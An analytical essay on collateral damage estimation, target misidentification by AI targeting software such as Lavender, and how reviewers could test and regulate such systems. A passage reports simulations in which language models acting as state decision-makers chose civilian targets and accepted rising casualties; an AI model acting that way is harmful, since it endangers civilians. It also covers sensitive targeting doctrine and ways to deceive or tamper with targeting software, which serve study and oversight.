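The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about the method's limits. They warn commanders never to treat the result as a precise casualty count, and they list several things it does not cover:

- weapons that malfunction or miss for unknown reasons
- passing cars, pedestrians and other civilians whose presence nobody could predict
- secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition
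- most direct-fire weapons, including tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, for which the procedure isn't required

When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate by voice, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method that increases the risk. If the only imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst can still produce an estimate but has to tell the commander about the additional risk. In a city under bombardment, thousands of people may move within a week, so an image can be out of date long before it is 90 days old.

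The method also concentrates on immediate casualties. CICDE asks planners to make a particular effort to consider indirect consequences, such as a hospital losing electricity after a strike on a power station, but the level 5 formula has no term for them.

### The target comes first

The formula also has no term for who the target is. Floor area, population density and distance from the explosion are the same whether the man in the building is a rocket unit commander or a delivery driver.

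The doctrine deals with the target's identity before collateral damage estimation begins. CICDE requires positive identification of the target, and confirmation that it is a lawful military objective, before any estimate. In the second phase of NATO's targeting cycle, a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff validates the target, which includes checking the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind it. In the third phase, staff analyse the collateral effects, starting from the list of validated targets.

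American analysts must consider identification at level 1 of collateral damage estimation (CDE). The Joint Chiefs of Staff call positive identification (PID) the first and most important step, and say that "Lack of PID stops the CDE process". But the analyst only confirms that somebody else has made the identification. The 2015 revision reworded the first question to make clear that identification is not primarily this analyst's job. Level 1 was called "Target Validation and Initial CDE Assessment" in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), and "Initial Analysis" by 2015.

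This division of labour is sensible because an expert on blast and building materials has no special ability to judge whether a man belongs to an armed group. But once identification is complete, collateral damage estimation does not catch a wrong target.

In a footnote to the 2015 text, the Joint Chiefs write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They give no figures, and the feedback they mention predates today's targeting software. The admission still matters because the estimation method assumes that misidentification has already been ruled out.

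It is also hard to decide what counts as an identification. The American and NATO definitions list visual recognition, electronic systems that tell friend from foe, and biometric devices. A score for how closely someone's phone records resemble a fighter's is not listed, though the wording leaves room for other techniques. NATO adds that positive identification provides "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective. If a headquarters treats a high score as enough for identification, it proceeds to the collateral damage estimate.

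The procedure can catch some mistakes about buildings. Analysts examine what the target building is used for and check it against a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. If software identifies a listed clinic as a weapons store, analysts should notice the mistake. Mistakes about people are harder to catch because armies have no comparable list of every civilian in a city. Analysts who watch a house to count its residents might see the suspect leave each morning to teach at a school, but only by chance, and only if they watch the house at all.

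### A hundred strikes on homes

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on the homes of suspected fighters. It estimates that each will kill four bystanders, and every estimate is exactly right. But ten of the 100 suspects are civilians.

The army expects 400 civilian deaths and the true figure is 410, because the ten misidentified men also die. An error of 2.5% would be excellent for a wartime forecast, but 50 of the dead, the ten men and the 40 people near them, died in strikes that had no lawful target.

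The total remains a poor warning even when the identifications are much worse:

| Suspects who are civilians | Estimated civilian deaths | Actual civilian deaths | Deaths in strikes with no lawful target | Civilian deaths per fighter killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 of 100 | 400 | 410 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 30 of 100 | 400 | 430 | 150 | 6.1 |
| 50 of 100 | 400 | 450 | 250 | 9.0 |

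In the last row, half of the targets are wrong, but the estimate of deaths is only 50 too low. The more bystanders an army expects to kill in each strike, the harder it is to detect wrong targets from the total death toll. At 15 bystanders per strike, ten wrong targets would raise the civilian toll from 1,500 to 1,510, though 160 people would die in strikes with no lawful target.

Not all of those strikes would be illegal, since an attacker who took every feasible step to verify a target can still make an honest mistake. The rules on distinction and precautions cover whether he took those steps. A collateral damage estimate can't show whether he did, because it measures incidental harm, which is harm to people near a lawful target.

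The strike on a vehicle near Barisha shows the same gap in a single attack. If anyone had estimated collateral damage beforehand, they would have counted people near the vehicle but not the two men who died, because they were inside it and the commander had taken it for an enemy vehicle.

### Should doubt about identity reduce the military advantage?

Proportionality requires an attacker to compare expected civilian harm with the anticipated military advantage. If the target may be a civilian, the attack may bring no military advantage, so it seems natural to give the anticipated advantage less weight.

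On the hypothetical list that is 90% correct, a strike that is certain to kill its target and four bystanders kills an average of 0.9 fighters and 4.1 civilians, because there is a 10% chance that the target is also a civilian. The ratio is about 4.6 civilian deaths per fighter, as in the table. On the list that is 74% correct, it is about 5.8. A commander who thought he could justify at most five civilian deaths for a fighter of this rank would approve the strike from the first list and refuse it from the second. If he ignored the chance that the target was a civilian, he would count four bystanders in both cases and approve both strikes.

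The rule's wording gives some support to discounting an uncertain advantage. "Expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage both lie in the future, and a reasonable person who anticipates a benefit considers how likely it is. Commanders presumably do this already when they doubt that a bomb will penetrate a bunker.

Some lawyers still reject discounting the military advantage for doubt about the target's identity. In their view, identity belongs to the rule on distinction, and an attacker must settle it before weighing advantage against incidental harm. However small that harm, he may attack only if he has reasonably concluded that the man is a fighter, and he may then count the full advantage of removing him. Discounting could also tempt a commander to weigh doubt instead of resolving it. He might attack a man who is probably a civilian because no one else is nearby, which the rule on doubt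 is meant to prevent.

That danger arises only if discounting replaces verification. Even when verification has removed enough doubt for an attack to be permissible, some doubt usually remains, and a reasonable commander seems to have no good reason to treat it as zero. Accounting for that doubt is difficult in practice because the commander receives the casualty estimate as a number but may not be told about the doubt over the target's identity.

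### Limits and headcounts in Gaza

The best-known allegations about casualty limits come from the Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect Lavender had marked. The officers said the army had allowed none in earlier operations against low-ranking militants. They also said that on several occasions it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

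The officers describe the Israeli figure of 15 or 20 as a standing permission that covered junior suspects as a class. Under the American system, exceeding the cutoff sent the decision to a higher authority, and a commander who stayed below it still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. The Israeli army checked the identities of junior suspects least, so the permission applied where a mistake was most likely.

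The officers also criticised how the army estimated the number of people in a house. In earlier wars, staff had checked how many people were in a building before a strike. In this one, according to Abraham, software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half of the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house with ten pre-war residents was counted as having five. One officer said the model had no connection with reality, and that the army once bombed a house without knowing that several families were sheltering in it.

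Even if the army knew exactly how many people had left, this method would give wrong figures for individual houses. Families tend to leave together, so after half of a neighbourhood has gone, many houses are empty and others are full or hold relatives from elsewhere. Five people per house may be the correct average but wrong for nearly every house. The army also reportedly waited to bomb a house until a tracked man seemed to have come home, and a house to which a man returns at night is more likely than most to have his family in it. The average would therefore tend to be too low for the houses that the army bombed.

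The IDF rejects this account. It says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. It hasn't published the limits it used or its estimates for particular strikes, so the figures of 15, 20 and 100 rest on anonymous testimony. If it published its estimates for some past strikes, without the intelligence behind them, outsiders could compare those estimates with the names of the dead.

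### Do the estimates come true?

The same comparison would be useful for American air campaigns. US Central Command used the method against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says the process is rigorous and that staff routinely update it with analysis of weapons and strikes. But the Pentagon has published little that would let outsiders compare its estimates with later counts, so its claim of rigor is hard to check.

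Collateral damage estimates are likely to err in both directions. The population tables assume the maximum normal density for each type of building, and the published radii are rounded up, which should make many estimates too high. The method also leaves out some people and explosions, which makes other estimates too low. These errors could cancel out across a campaign even if individual estimates were badly wrong, so a useful study would have to compare estimates with outcomes strike by strike.

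Defense Daily quotes a proposal to correct systematic errors in the model used to estimate casualties. If the model overestimates casualties, correcting it would give commanders more freedom. If it underestimates them, "a recalibration of the process could remedy that error." The proposal doesn't show which error is more common.

Any such study also needs a reliable count of civilian deaths, and official American counts have been low, as in Somalia. If nobody investigates a strike, an estimate of zero civilian deaths can look accurate even when civilians were killed.

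Misidentification distorts the comparison further. Suppose that in the hypothetical campaign with ten wrong targets, the army's records still list all 100 dead suspects as fighters. The army then counts 400 dead civilians, exactly as it predicted, and concludes that its method is accurate. Recalibration can't correct this error, because the ten misidentified people are missing from both the estimated and the counted civilian deaths.

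### Do numbers displace judgement?

Some legal scholars would object to numerical tools even if the estimates were accurate. They argue that proportionality is a judgement about a particular situation that no calculation can make, and that numbers gradually replace that judgement.

Part of their argument concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. If the cutoff is twenty deaths, an officer may come to see a strike with an estimate of twelve as unproblematic, although twelve deaths could be excessive for a minor target. The cutoff may also draw attention away from precautions. The law requires an attacker first to avoid or minimise harm and then to weigh what remains, but an officer whose estimate is already below the cutoff has less reason to look for ways to reduce it from twelve to four.

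These scholars also worry about what the numbers omit. In Vietnam, American commanders measured their control of the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which turned enemy presence and government control into statistics. The system relied on subjective and manipulated reports, and its results failed to capture conditions in the villages. Similarly, a casualty estimate leaves out families who lose their homes or a district that loses its water supply, and a busy commander may treat whatever has no number as unimportant. The scholars argue that software makes this worse because it produces figures faster than anyone can question them.

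A related argument is about human agency in legal reasoning. The test in IHL is what a reasonable commander would decide, and commanders learn what is reasonable through training, experience and discussion with others who apply the same law. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol refers to "common sense and good faith" and allows a fairly broad margin of judgement. A machine-learning system that labelled attacks proportionate or disproportionate would instead measure how closely a new case resembled its training data, and it could not value a human life. On this argument, such a system is unfit for the purpose however well it performs in tests. Software that only supplies information, such as a casualty estimate, is more acceptable but still shapes the decision, because it selects what the commander sees.

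There is also a strong case for a numerical cutoff. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who once advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, wanted to keep the one the Pentagon removed. She told Defense Daily that without a cutoff "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable civilian harm. Corn has explained that the cutoff was meant to send harder decisions to more senior people, not to define what the law allows.

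An American analyst also has to record the assumptions behind a numerical estimate in the target's electronic file. If an investigator later finds that the analyst assumed two residents in a house where eleven people died, she can ask what that figure was based on. She can do much less with a commander's statement that he considered the harm acceptable. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* defends such procedures, though its writers have served in military operations and admit that their perspective may bias them.

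The two sides disagree less than it seems, since few defenders of cutoffs claim that a formula can decide what is excessive, and a critic can accept a headcount as evidence. How an army uses the number matters more. A cutoff can add judgement by making a senior officer look at a strike again, or remove it by letting a junior officer stop thinking.

Neither side's argument fully addresses wrongly identified targets. An estimate of "four civilian casualties" does not include the chance that the target is also a civilian. If anchoring works as the critics describe, a commander will focus on the casualty figure and overlook the risk of misidentification.

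### Software that makes the estimate

Armies automated parts of this work long before recent advances in AI. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs authorised two programs for collateral damage estimation, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. Their 2015 method can be used with or without software, and a technical group has to approve the tools that calculate weapon effects. The level 5 formula is only multiplication, so a program that applies it faster and without mistakes is a clear improvement.

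The inputs are harder to automate. Somebody has to decide how many people are in a building tonight and what its walls are made of, and machine learning could plausibly help with both. But Abraham's sources describe an Israeli program that automated one input by reducing the number of residents by the share who had left, which may have made estimates worse. An analyst who receives only the final figure can't tell whether it came from watching the house or from a district average.

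Some programs also combine tasks that the doctrine separates. The American Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine helps staff locate and characterise targets, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage. This saves time and avoids copying errors, but it can carry a mistake from one step into the next. Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother, and an army uses that phone's data to score its owner, to find the house where he sleeps and to count the other phones there. Every step may work as designed, and the estimate may correctly count four other people in the house, without revealing that the target is the brother rather than the militant.

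## What could a reviewer test and require before such a system is used?

The most useful evidence for a reviewer would be the system's error rate in the conditions where the army plans to use it. Measuring that rate reliably is expensive. Once the reviewer has approved the system, somebody also has to ensure that the army uses it only in those conditions.

### What 300 checks can show

If testers draw 300 names at random from a target list, investigate each person independently and find no civilians, they can conclude with 95% confidence that civilians make up less than about 1% of the list, but not that it contains none. If 1% of the names belonged to civilians, a random sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks that find no civilians.

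If the testers find 30 civilians among the 300, their best estimate is 10%, but the result is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 14%. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people at its peak. On a list of that size, those rates would mean about 2,600 to 5,200 civilians.

The result also depends on whom the testers check. Suppose they run the software on 300 people they already know to be civilians, and it flags none of them. This is much weaker evidence than the similar result above, because the software could still flag up to 1% of civilians. In the first hypothetical example, that rate made more than a quarter of the listed names wrong, yet that system would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 300 civilians. A reviewer should therefore ask for checks of names the system has flagged, in a population like the one the army will screen.

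Small samples become even less informative when testers divide them. Three hundred names spread evenly over six districts leave 50 per district, and even if all 50 are correct, the test rules out only error rates above about 6% in that district. A separate figure for people just above the threshold, where errors are likely to be most common, would also rest on only part of the sample. Even 300 names would take one analyst more than a year to check if a proper investigation of each takes a working day.

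### Where the correct answers come from

Testers need to know who really is a fighter, and the easiest source is the army's own files. But the developers probably trained the system on the same files. Suppose 8% of the men listed there as fighters are civilians. A system that reproduced the files perfectly would score 100% on the test and still be wrong about 8% of the men it listed as fighters.

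Better test answers come from evidence the system never used. Testers could compare old recommendations with what the army later learned from prisoners or captured membership records, or have analysts investigate a sample of names without seeing the system's scores. But captured fighters may differ from those who escape, and the analysts' sources may not be independent. A reviewer should at least ask where the test answers came from. If nobody can say, the reviewer should treat a high test result as showing only that the system agrees with the files.

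The army could also run the software alongside its ordinary procedure for a month without attacking anyone on the software's recommendation. Investigators could then examine samples from the software's list of targets and the human analysts' list. Before anyone had died because of the software's errors, the army would have the comparison with human analysts that the public record lacks.

### When conditions change

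Even a large sample with independent answers represents only the period and place it came from. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to assemble data covering every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully replicate one. Buchan adds that developers may have trained a system on incomplete, biased or artificially generated data, so it may behave unpredictably in new surroundings.

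The enemy also adapts. Fighters who learn that frequent changes of phone attract attention can keep the same phone, so that the software misses more of them, or leave it with a relative when they go out, so that the software may flag the relative. Buchan also describes deliberate deception, such as altering the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military vehicle. An attacker who gained access to the software during development could reprogram it to pick out civilians.

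Testers can look for some of these failures in advance. They can delete part of the phone data, assign phones to the wrong relatives, or add thousands of displaced families to the test population, and then record when precision drops. The reviewer can use those results to limit how the system is used. But nobody can test every response an enemy might invent, so the army also has to take new samples after it starts using the system.

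Repeated sampling works only if the system stays the same long enough to measure. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say that systems able to learn in real time and alter their own program almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that forces need before fielding a weapon. A target recommendation system doesn't have to learn in real time. Engineers can train a new version separately and keep the old one in service until they have the new version's test results.

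### Testing guidance and language models

In April 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a framework for planning tests of AI models. Blanchard and Bruun cite it as an example of how users can evaluate a system's performance. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered standard testing methods for national security AI, due by 3 October. For a particular target list, a legal reviewer would still have to decide which errors to count, in which population, and how many are acceptable.

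Language models need additional tests because they can propose whole courses of action as well as names. Drinkall (2025) developed one method in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. He ran 90 simulations, set in three regions, in which three models acted as the decision-makers of countries in a crisis lasting several turns. He measured how often a model chose civilian targets, how often it chose targets with both civilian and military uses, and the average and highest simulated civilian casualties it accepted.

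All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. These models are far behind those available in late 2026, so the figures are little guide to what an army would buy now, but the method is still useful. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a test of single questions would have missed. The gap between models also suggests that replacing one language model with another can change what a system recommends, even if the rest of the product looks the same to its users.

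Drinkall does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, or to score decisions against objectively correct answers. His simulation tests which kinds of target a model chooses, whereas Lavender's errors were about people's identities. A model could reject every strike on a school and still misidentify a delivery driver as a courier. An army that uses a language model to summarise intelligence files and then propose targets would need to test both target choice and identification, using the exact model version and instructions it plans to use.

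### When does a changed system count as new?

Military software changes all the time, and Buchan would require another review only after a material change. A state would have to repeat the review if software that defends its own networks gained the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, but not if engineers made an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel.

Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends legal review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan also lists Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among the supporters of review throughout a system's life. Assaad and Dorsey make a similar argument about decision-support software, because a single early review may not cover a model that changes after deployment.

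Both approaches require a new review when the software acquires a new function. Assaad and Dorsey call such a change "intention creep", citing Project Maven, which operators adapted from video analysis to targeting. Buchan similarly says that a state must review police surveillance software when it decides to use it in armed conflict. Changes that do not alter the function are harder to classify.

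| Change | Buchan's material-change test | Review throughout the system's life |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | A new review only if the results differ materially | Testers compare the versions and lawyers see the results |
| The army lowers the threshold | Arguably material, though the function is the same | The change prompts a check |
| The army moves the system to another theatre | Unclear, because the product is the same but its expected use is not | The army tests it locally before use |

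Lowering the threshold needs no new code, but it can add many civilians to the list. Suppose the hypothetical army starts with the better system, which finds 90% of the 30,000 fighters and flags 0.3% of civilians. It lowers the threshold to find 95% of the fighters, and the share of civilians flagged rises to 1%. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 6,790 civilians. Precision for the whole list falls from 90% to about 75%, but only 18% of the added names are fighters. A reviewer who approved the original list would very probably not have approved the added names, so the change should count as material.

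Moving the system to another theatre can do as much damage, because both the base rate and the meaning of the data may change. Buchan could treat the army's practice in the new place as a new method of warfare, but it would be more reliable to approve the system only for a named area and population. The army would then need new approval to use it elsewhere, and nobody would have to decide whether moving unchanged software counts as altering it.

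A retrained model is the hardest case because nobody can tell from the code how its recommendations will change. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, testers need to check about 700 names from each version. A ministry has to measure a change before it can call it immaterial, so Buchan's test depends on much of the regular testing that supporters of lifecycle review want. How often a lawyer must look at the results remains in dispute.

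Reviewers could specify in the approval which changes to the system would require a new legal review. They might let engineers correct faults and retrain the model without one, as long as each version passed the same test, but require one for a lower threshold, a new source of data, a new area or a fall in precision below a stated level. A small legal branch would then not have to write a full opinion every month.

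Lawyers who review cyber tools have faced the same difficulty with code that keeps changing. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), use the timing of those reviews to consider when an AI tool that learns should be reviewed again. They also suggest that the assessment frameworks and toolkits developed for cyber weapons could support reviews of AI. Standard questions would help a lawyer who has to judge an update in a day, provided the questions cover the population and the checking procedure as well as the code.

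A different cyber precedent is riskier. Buchan reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could be enough without a formal review. That would suit urgent updates, but a headquarters adviser may have no one to test them.

### Conditions a reviewer could attach

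An approval can limit where forces use the system, whom they screen and at what threshold. These limits are among the easiest to enforce because engineers can build them into the software. For example, the software could block records from outside the approved area, or require authorisation from a higher headquarters before anyone lowers the threshold. A condition that analysts may use the names only as leads is much harder to enforce, since the software can't control what they do with the names.

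Buchan suggests that a review of Where's Daddy?, the Israeli program that tracked suspects to their homes, should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful collateral damage assessment before each attack. It should also require them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller or more precise munition. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly repeat what the law already requires, and they would not help commanders discover if the tracked man is a civilian. A reviewer could also require someone to confirm the target's identity and presence shortly before the strike, without relying on the phone that the software tracked.

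More generally, the approval could require at least one piece of evidence about each target that did not come from the data behind the score. The software could block a target's file until an analyst enters such evidence, and an auditor could later check whether it was independent. A hurried analyst could still enter a worthless report to release the file. The approval should also say who may relax the requirement, because commanders will want to relax it when a war begins and the pressure for targets is greatest, as reportedly happened in Israel.

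Minimum checking procedures are only partly enforceable. An army can record how long an analyst keeps a file open, but not whether she reads it. A limit on workload is still worthwhile because it shows how much analyst time a long list requires. If every name needs at least half an hour, an analyst can check 20 in a ten-hour shift, and 100 analysts need more than 18 days for the 36,700 names on the first hypothetical list. An army that plans to check the list in a weekend with 100 analysts would therefore not meet the half-hour minimum.

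The army could directly measure how well analysts catch the software's mistakes by adding test files to their queue. Some files would describe known civilians of the kind the software tends to flag, and others would describe known fighters, so that an analyst could not score well by rejecting everybody. The results would show whether analysts remove 20% or 80% of wrongly listed civilians. The software would have to withdraw each test file automatically after the analyst's decision, because a test file that reached a strike planner could get a real person killed.

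Logging is easier because software can do it without relying on a tired person to cooperate. A useful log would record the model version, the data and threshold behind each recommendation, who approved or rejected it, how long they took and their reasons. Blanchard and Bruun also mention assigning responsibility for how analysts weigh a system's output and communicate it in wider intelligence assessments. A commander who can see which parts of a file came from software at least knows where to direct questions. But a log won't protect anyone if the unit that made the mistakes can delete it or is the only one allowed to read it.

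Audits after strikes would test the whole process, including the human check. Auditors should choose cases at random, because the army receives complaints only from places where someone survives and knows where to send them. The army may be unable to send anyone to a district it bombed but does not control, and its own files may repeat the original mistake. Auditors can partly compensate by consulting outside casualty records and by following up people whom the system recommended as targets but the army did not attack. But those people may differ from the ones it did attack, so following them up cannot replace investigating strikes.

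The reviewer could also require the army to suspend the system when errors exceed a limit, but the effect of this rule depends heavily on how it treats uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10%, auditors check 50 recommendations a month, and the army suspends the system if they find ten or more errors. A system exactly at the limit would have only about a 2% chance of being suspended in a given month, but a system whose error rate had doubled to 20% would still pass about 44% of the time.

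A reviewer could reverse the burden of proof and let the army continue using the system only while its audits show that the error rate is probably below 10%. With 50 checks, the system would pass only if the auditors found at most one error, so even a system with a true rate of 5% would usually fail. The army would have to pay for larger audits to keep such a system in service. That seems right, because under the opposite rule civilians bear the risk that a small sample misses a high error rate.

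A legal opinion does not by itself make these conditions binding. If the ministry puts them into orders and operating procedures, officers can face discipline for ignoring them. Someone outside the targeting unit also needs the authority to switch the system off. Otherwise, the officer who depends on it for targets will decide whether its errors are serious enough to stop using it.

### What the company knows

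The supplier may hold most of the evidence a reviewer needs. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), say that companies may have extensive performance data but that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it with the state. McClelland, the former British reviewer, quoted by Buchan, warned long before current AI that suppliers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". Reviewers have a legal duty to make an independent judgement, which is hard to do with only the supplier's marketing material.

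A ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It could insist on the raw results of both failed and successful tests, a description of the training data, permission to run its own tests, and notice of every update. It would also need the right to keep an old version running while testers examine the new one. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make proof of legal compliance a condition of purchase. A company can prove only part of this, because it does not know how long an army's analysts will have for each name. Assaad and Dorsey also say that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have satisfied the formal criteria of a review, and that the larger problem was how the army used them.

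Fast procurement makes it harder for reviewers to get access to the system. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing it after delivery. A review process that waits for a finished product may therefore start too late or examine a version that will soon be replaced. Goussac and Liivoja want states to plan where legal review fits into accelerated purchasing. A trial alongside the ordinary procedure would also help, since the army could start using the software quickly while testers collected evidence.

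### A state that judges itself

All these safeguards depend on the state that wants to use the system. Its lawyers decide whether a review is necessary, its testers choose the sample, its commanders apply the conditions, and the results usually stay secret. A civilian whom the software wrongly lists as a target cannot appeal against an approval he doesn't know about. Better statistics do not solve this problem, because a government can ignore a bad result or choose not to run the test.

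When states wrote the Protocol, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea lacked widespread support, and Article 36 left the reviews to each government. Goussac and Liivoja note that states still have no agreed way to verify one another's military AI. A new international inspectorate seems unlikely because it would need access to intelligence sources that governments conceal even from allies.

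A national body, such as an inspector outside the armed forces or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, could provide some independence without publishing secrets. It could compare the audits with the conditions and report publicly whether the army had complied. States that buy the system from abroad can also provide a second opinion, because each must review it for itself, but their reviews add little if they all rely on the same supplier's test.

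Shared good practices are the most modest remedy. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed some in 2022, and France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, according to Buchan. Goussac and Liivoja were preparing a longer set with other specialists in 2025, and they argue that a state builds confidence by being open about how it reviews weapons, even when it keeps the results secret. A government that has never reviewed a weapon could copy a procedure much faster than it could negotiate a treaty. But good practices are voluntary, and a state that publishes an excellent procedure can still apply it badly.

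*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36 (named after the treaty provision), goes much further. It calls on states to stop using AI to generate target recommendations until they have agreed international rules. Those rules would prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions and recognise people's right to keep their personal data out of these systems. They would also require states to make the process traceable and to disclose what functions they use and what harm results.

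A traceability requirement would make the logs described above an international obligation, and a requirement to disclose harm would partly answer the objection about secrecy. The phrase "primary basis" needs a clearer definition, because an officer who listened for a man's voice for 20 seconds could claim to have made the decision even though the software had supplied nearly all the evidence. A requirement for independent evidence about each target would be easier to check.

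The right to withhold data would be hard to exercise in war. A resident of a city under attack can hardly ask the enemy's intelligence service to delete her records, and fighters would make the same request. Protection against companies that pass on personal data is more realistic, and the group Article 36 wants states to require it. Buchan argues that, under existing law, reviewers must consider the human right to privacy when a system relies on mass surveillance, and may tell commanders to consider limiting the scope, duration and intensity of that surveillance. Lawyers dispute how the right to privacy applies in war.

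The advocacy group Article 36 says that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the civilian harm already seen in real conflicts. That is a reasonable answer to governments that promise greater precision and release no figures. But the case for a complete halt depends partly on how much of that harm it would prevent, which is uncertain because nobody has published a comparison of the same force with and without the software.

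### Would the new United Nations talks cover it?

Blanchard and Bruun write that states could address decision-support systems in international policy by adding them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, creating a separate process, or leaving them to broader discussions of military AI.

Adding target recommendation systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons would draw on more than a decade of expertise on human control. In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to further talks on rules for autonomous weapons, with 2028 as the target date (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). They could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

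The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, has agreed on a definition that does not appear to cover software that only recommends targets. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally described such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed definition, which covers systems that can do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that sends names to an analyst does not engage a target, and people intervene before any attack.

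The boundary becomes less clear if the army loads the list into an armed drone that finds and attacks the people on it. A United Nations transcript of the September session records a distinction between a specific group of targets that the people planning the attack "have themselves determined" and a category within which the system chooses. A system can apparently fall outside the definition if the planners choose the specific group, but letting it choose within a category does not exclude it. If software drew up the list and an officer approved 200 names in an hour, it is debatable whether he determined the group himself. The drafters could settle this without widening their mandate, because the drone is a weapon that engages targets.

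States already struggle to agree in these talks, and they would have to expand them to cover the rest of decision support. Blanchard and Bruun warn that discussion of such a broad subject could become superficial, while a narrower discussion would include only the systems most like autonomous weapons. The expert group has also avoided rules about particular technologies, so it might overlook problems specific to AI, such as those caused by training data.

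A separate process could deal directly with data, error rates and checking procedures, perhaps under the UN General Assembly or the international summits on responsible military AI. It would take time and money, and its rules might conflict with those on autonomous weapons where the two kinds of system overlap. Leaving the subject to broader discussions would avoid that conflict, but Blanchard and Bruun expect the results to be too general to reduce the specific risks. They recommend that states consider a separate process, but they don't insist on one.

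A separate process limited to targeting looks like the best of the three, because a group that also had to discuss supply software and conflict forecasting would probably never reach details such as sample sizes. The process could start by asking states to report whether they had reviewed each target recommendation system, what population they had tested it on, and who had the power to suspend it.
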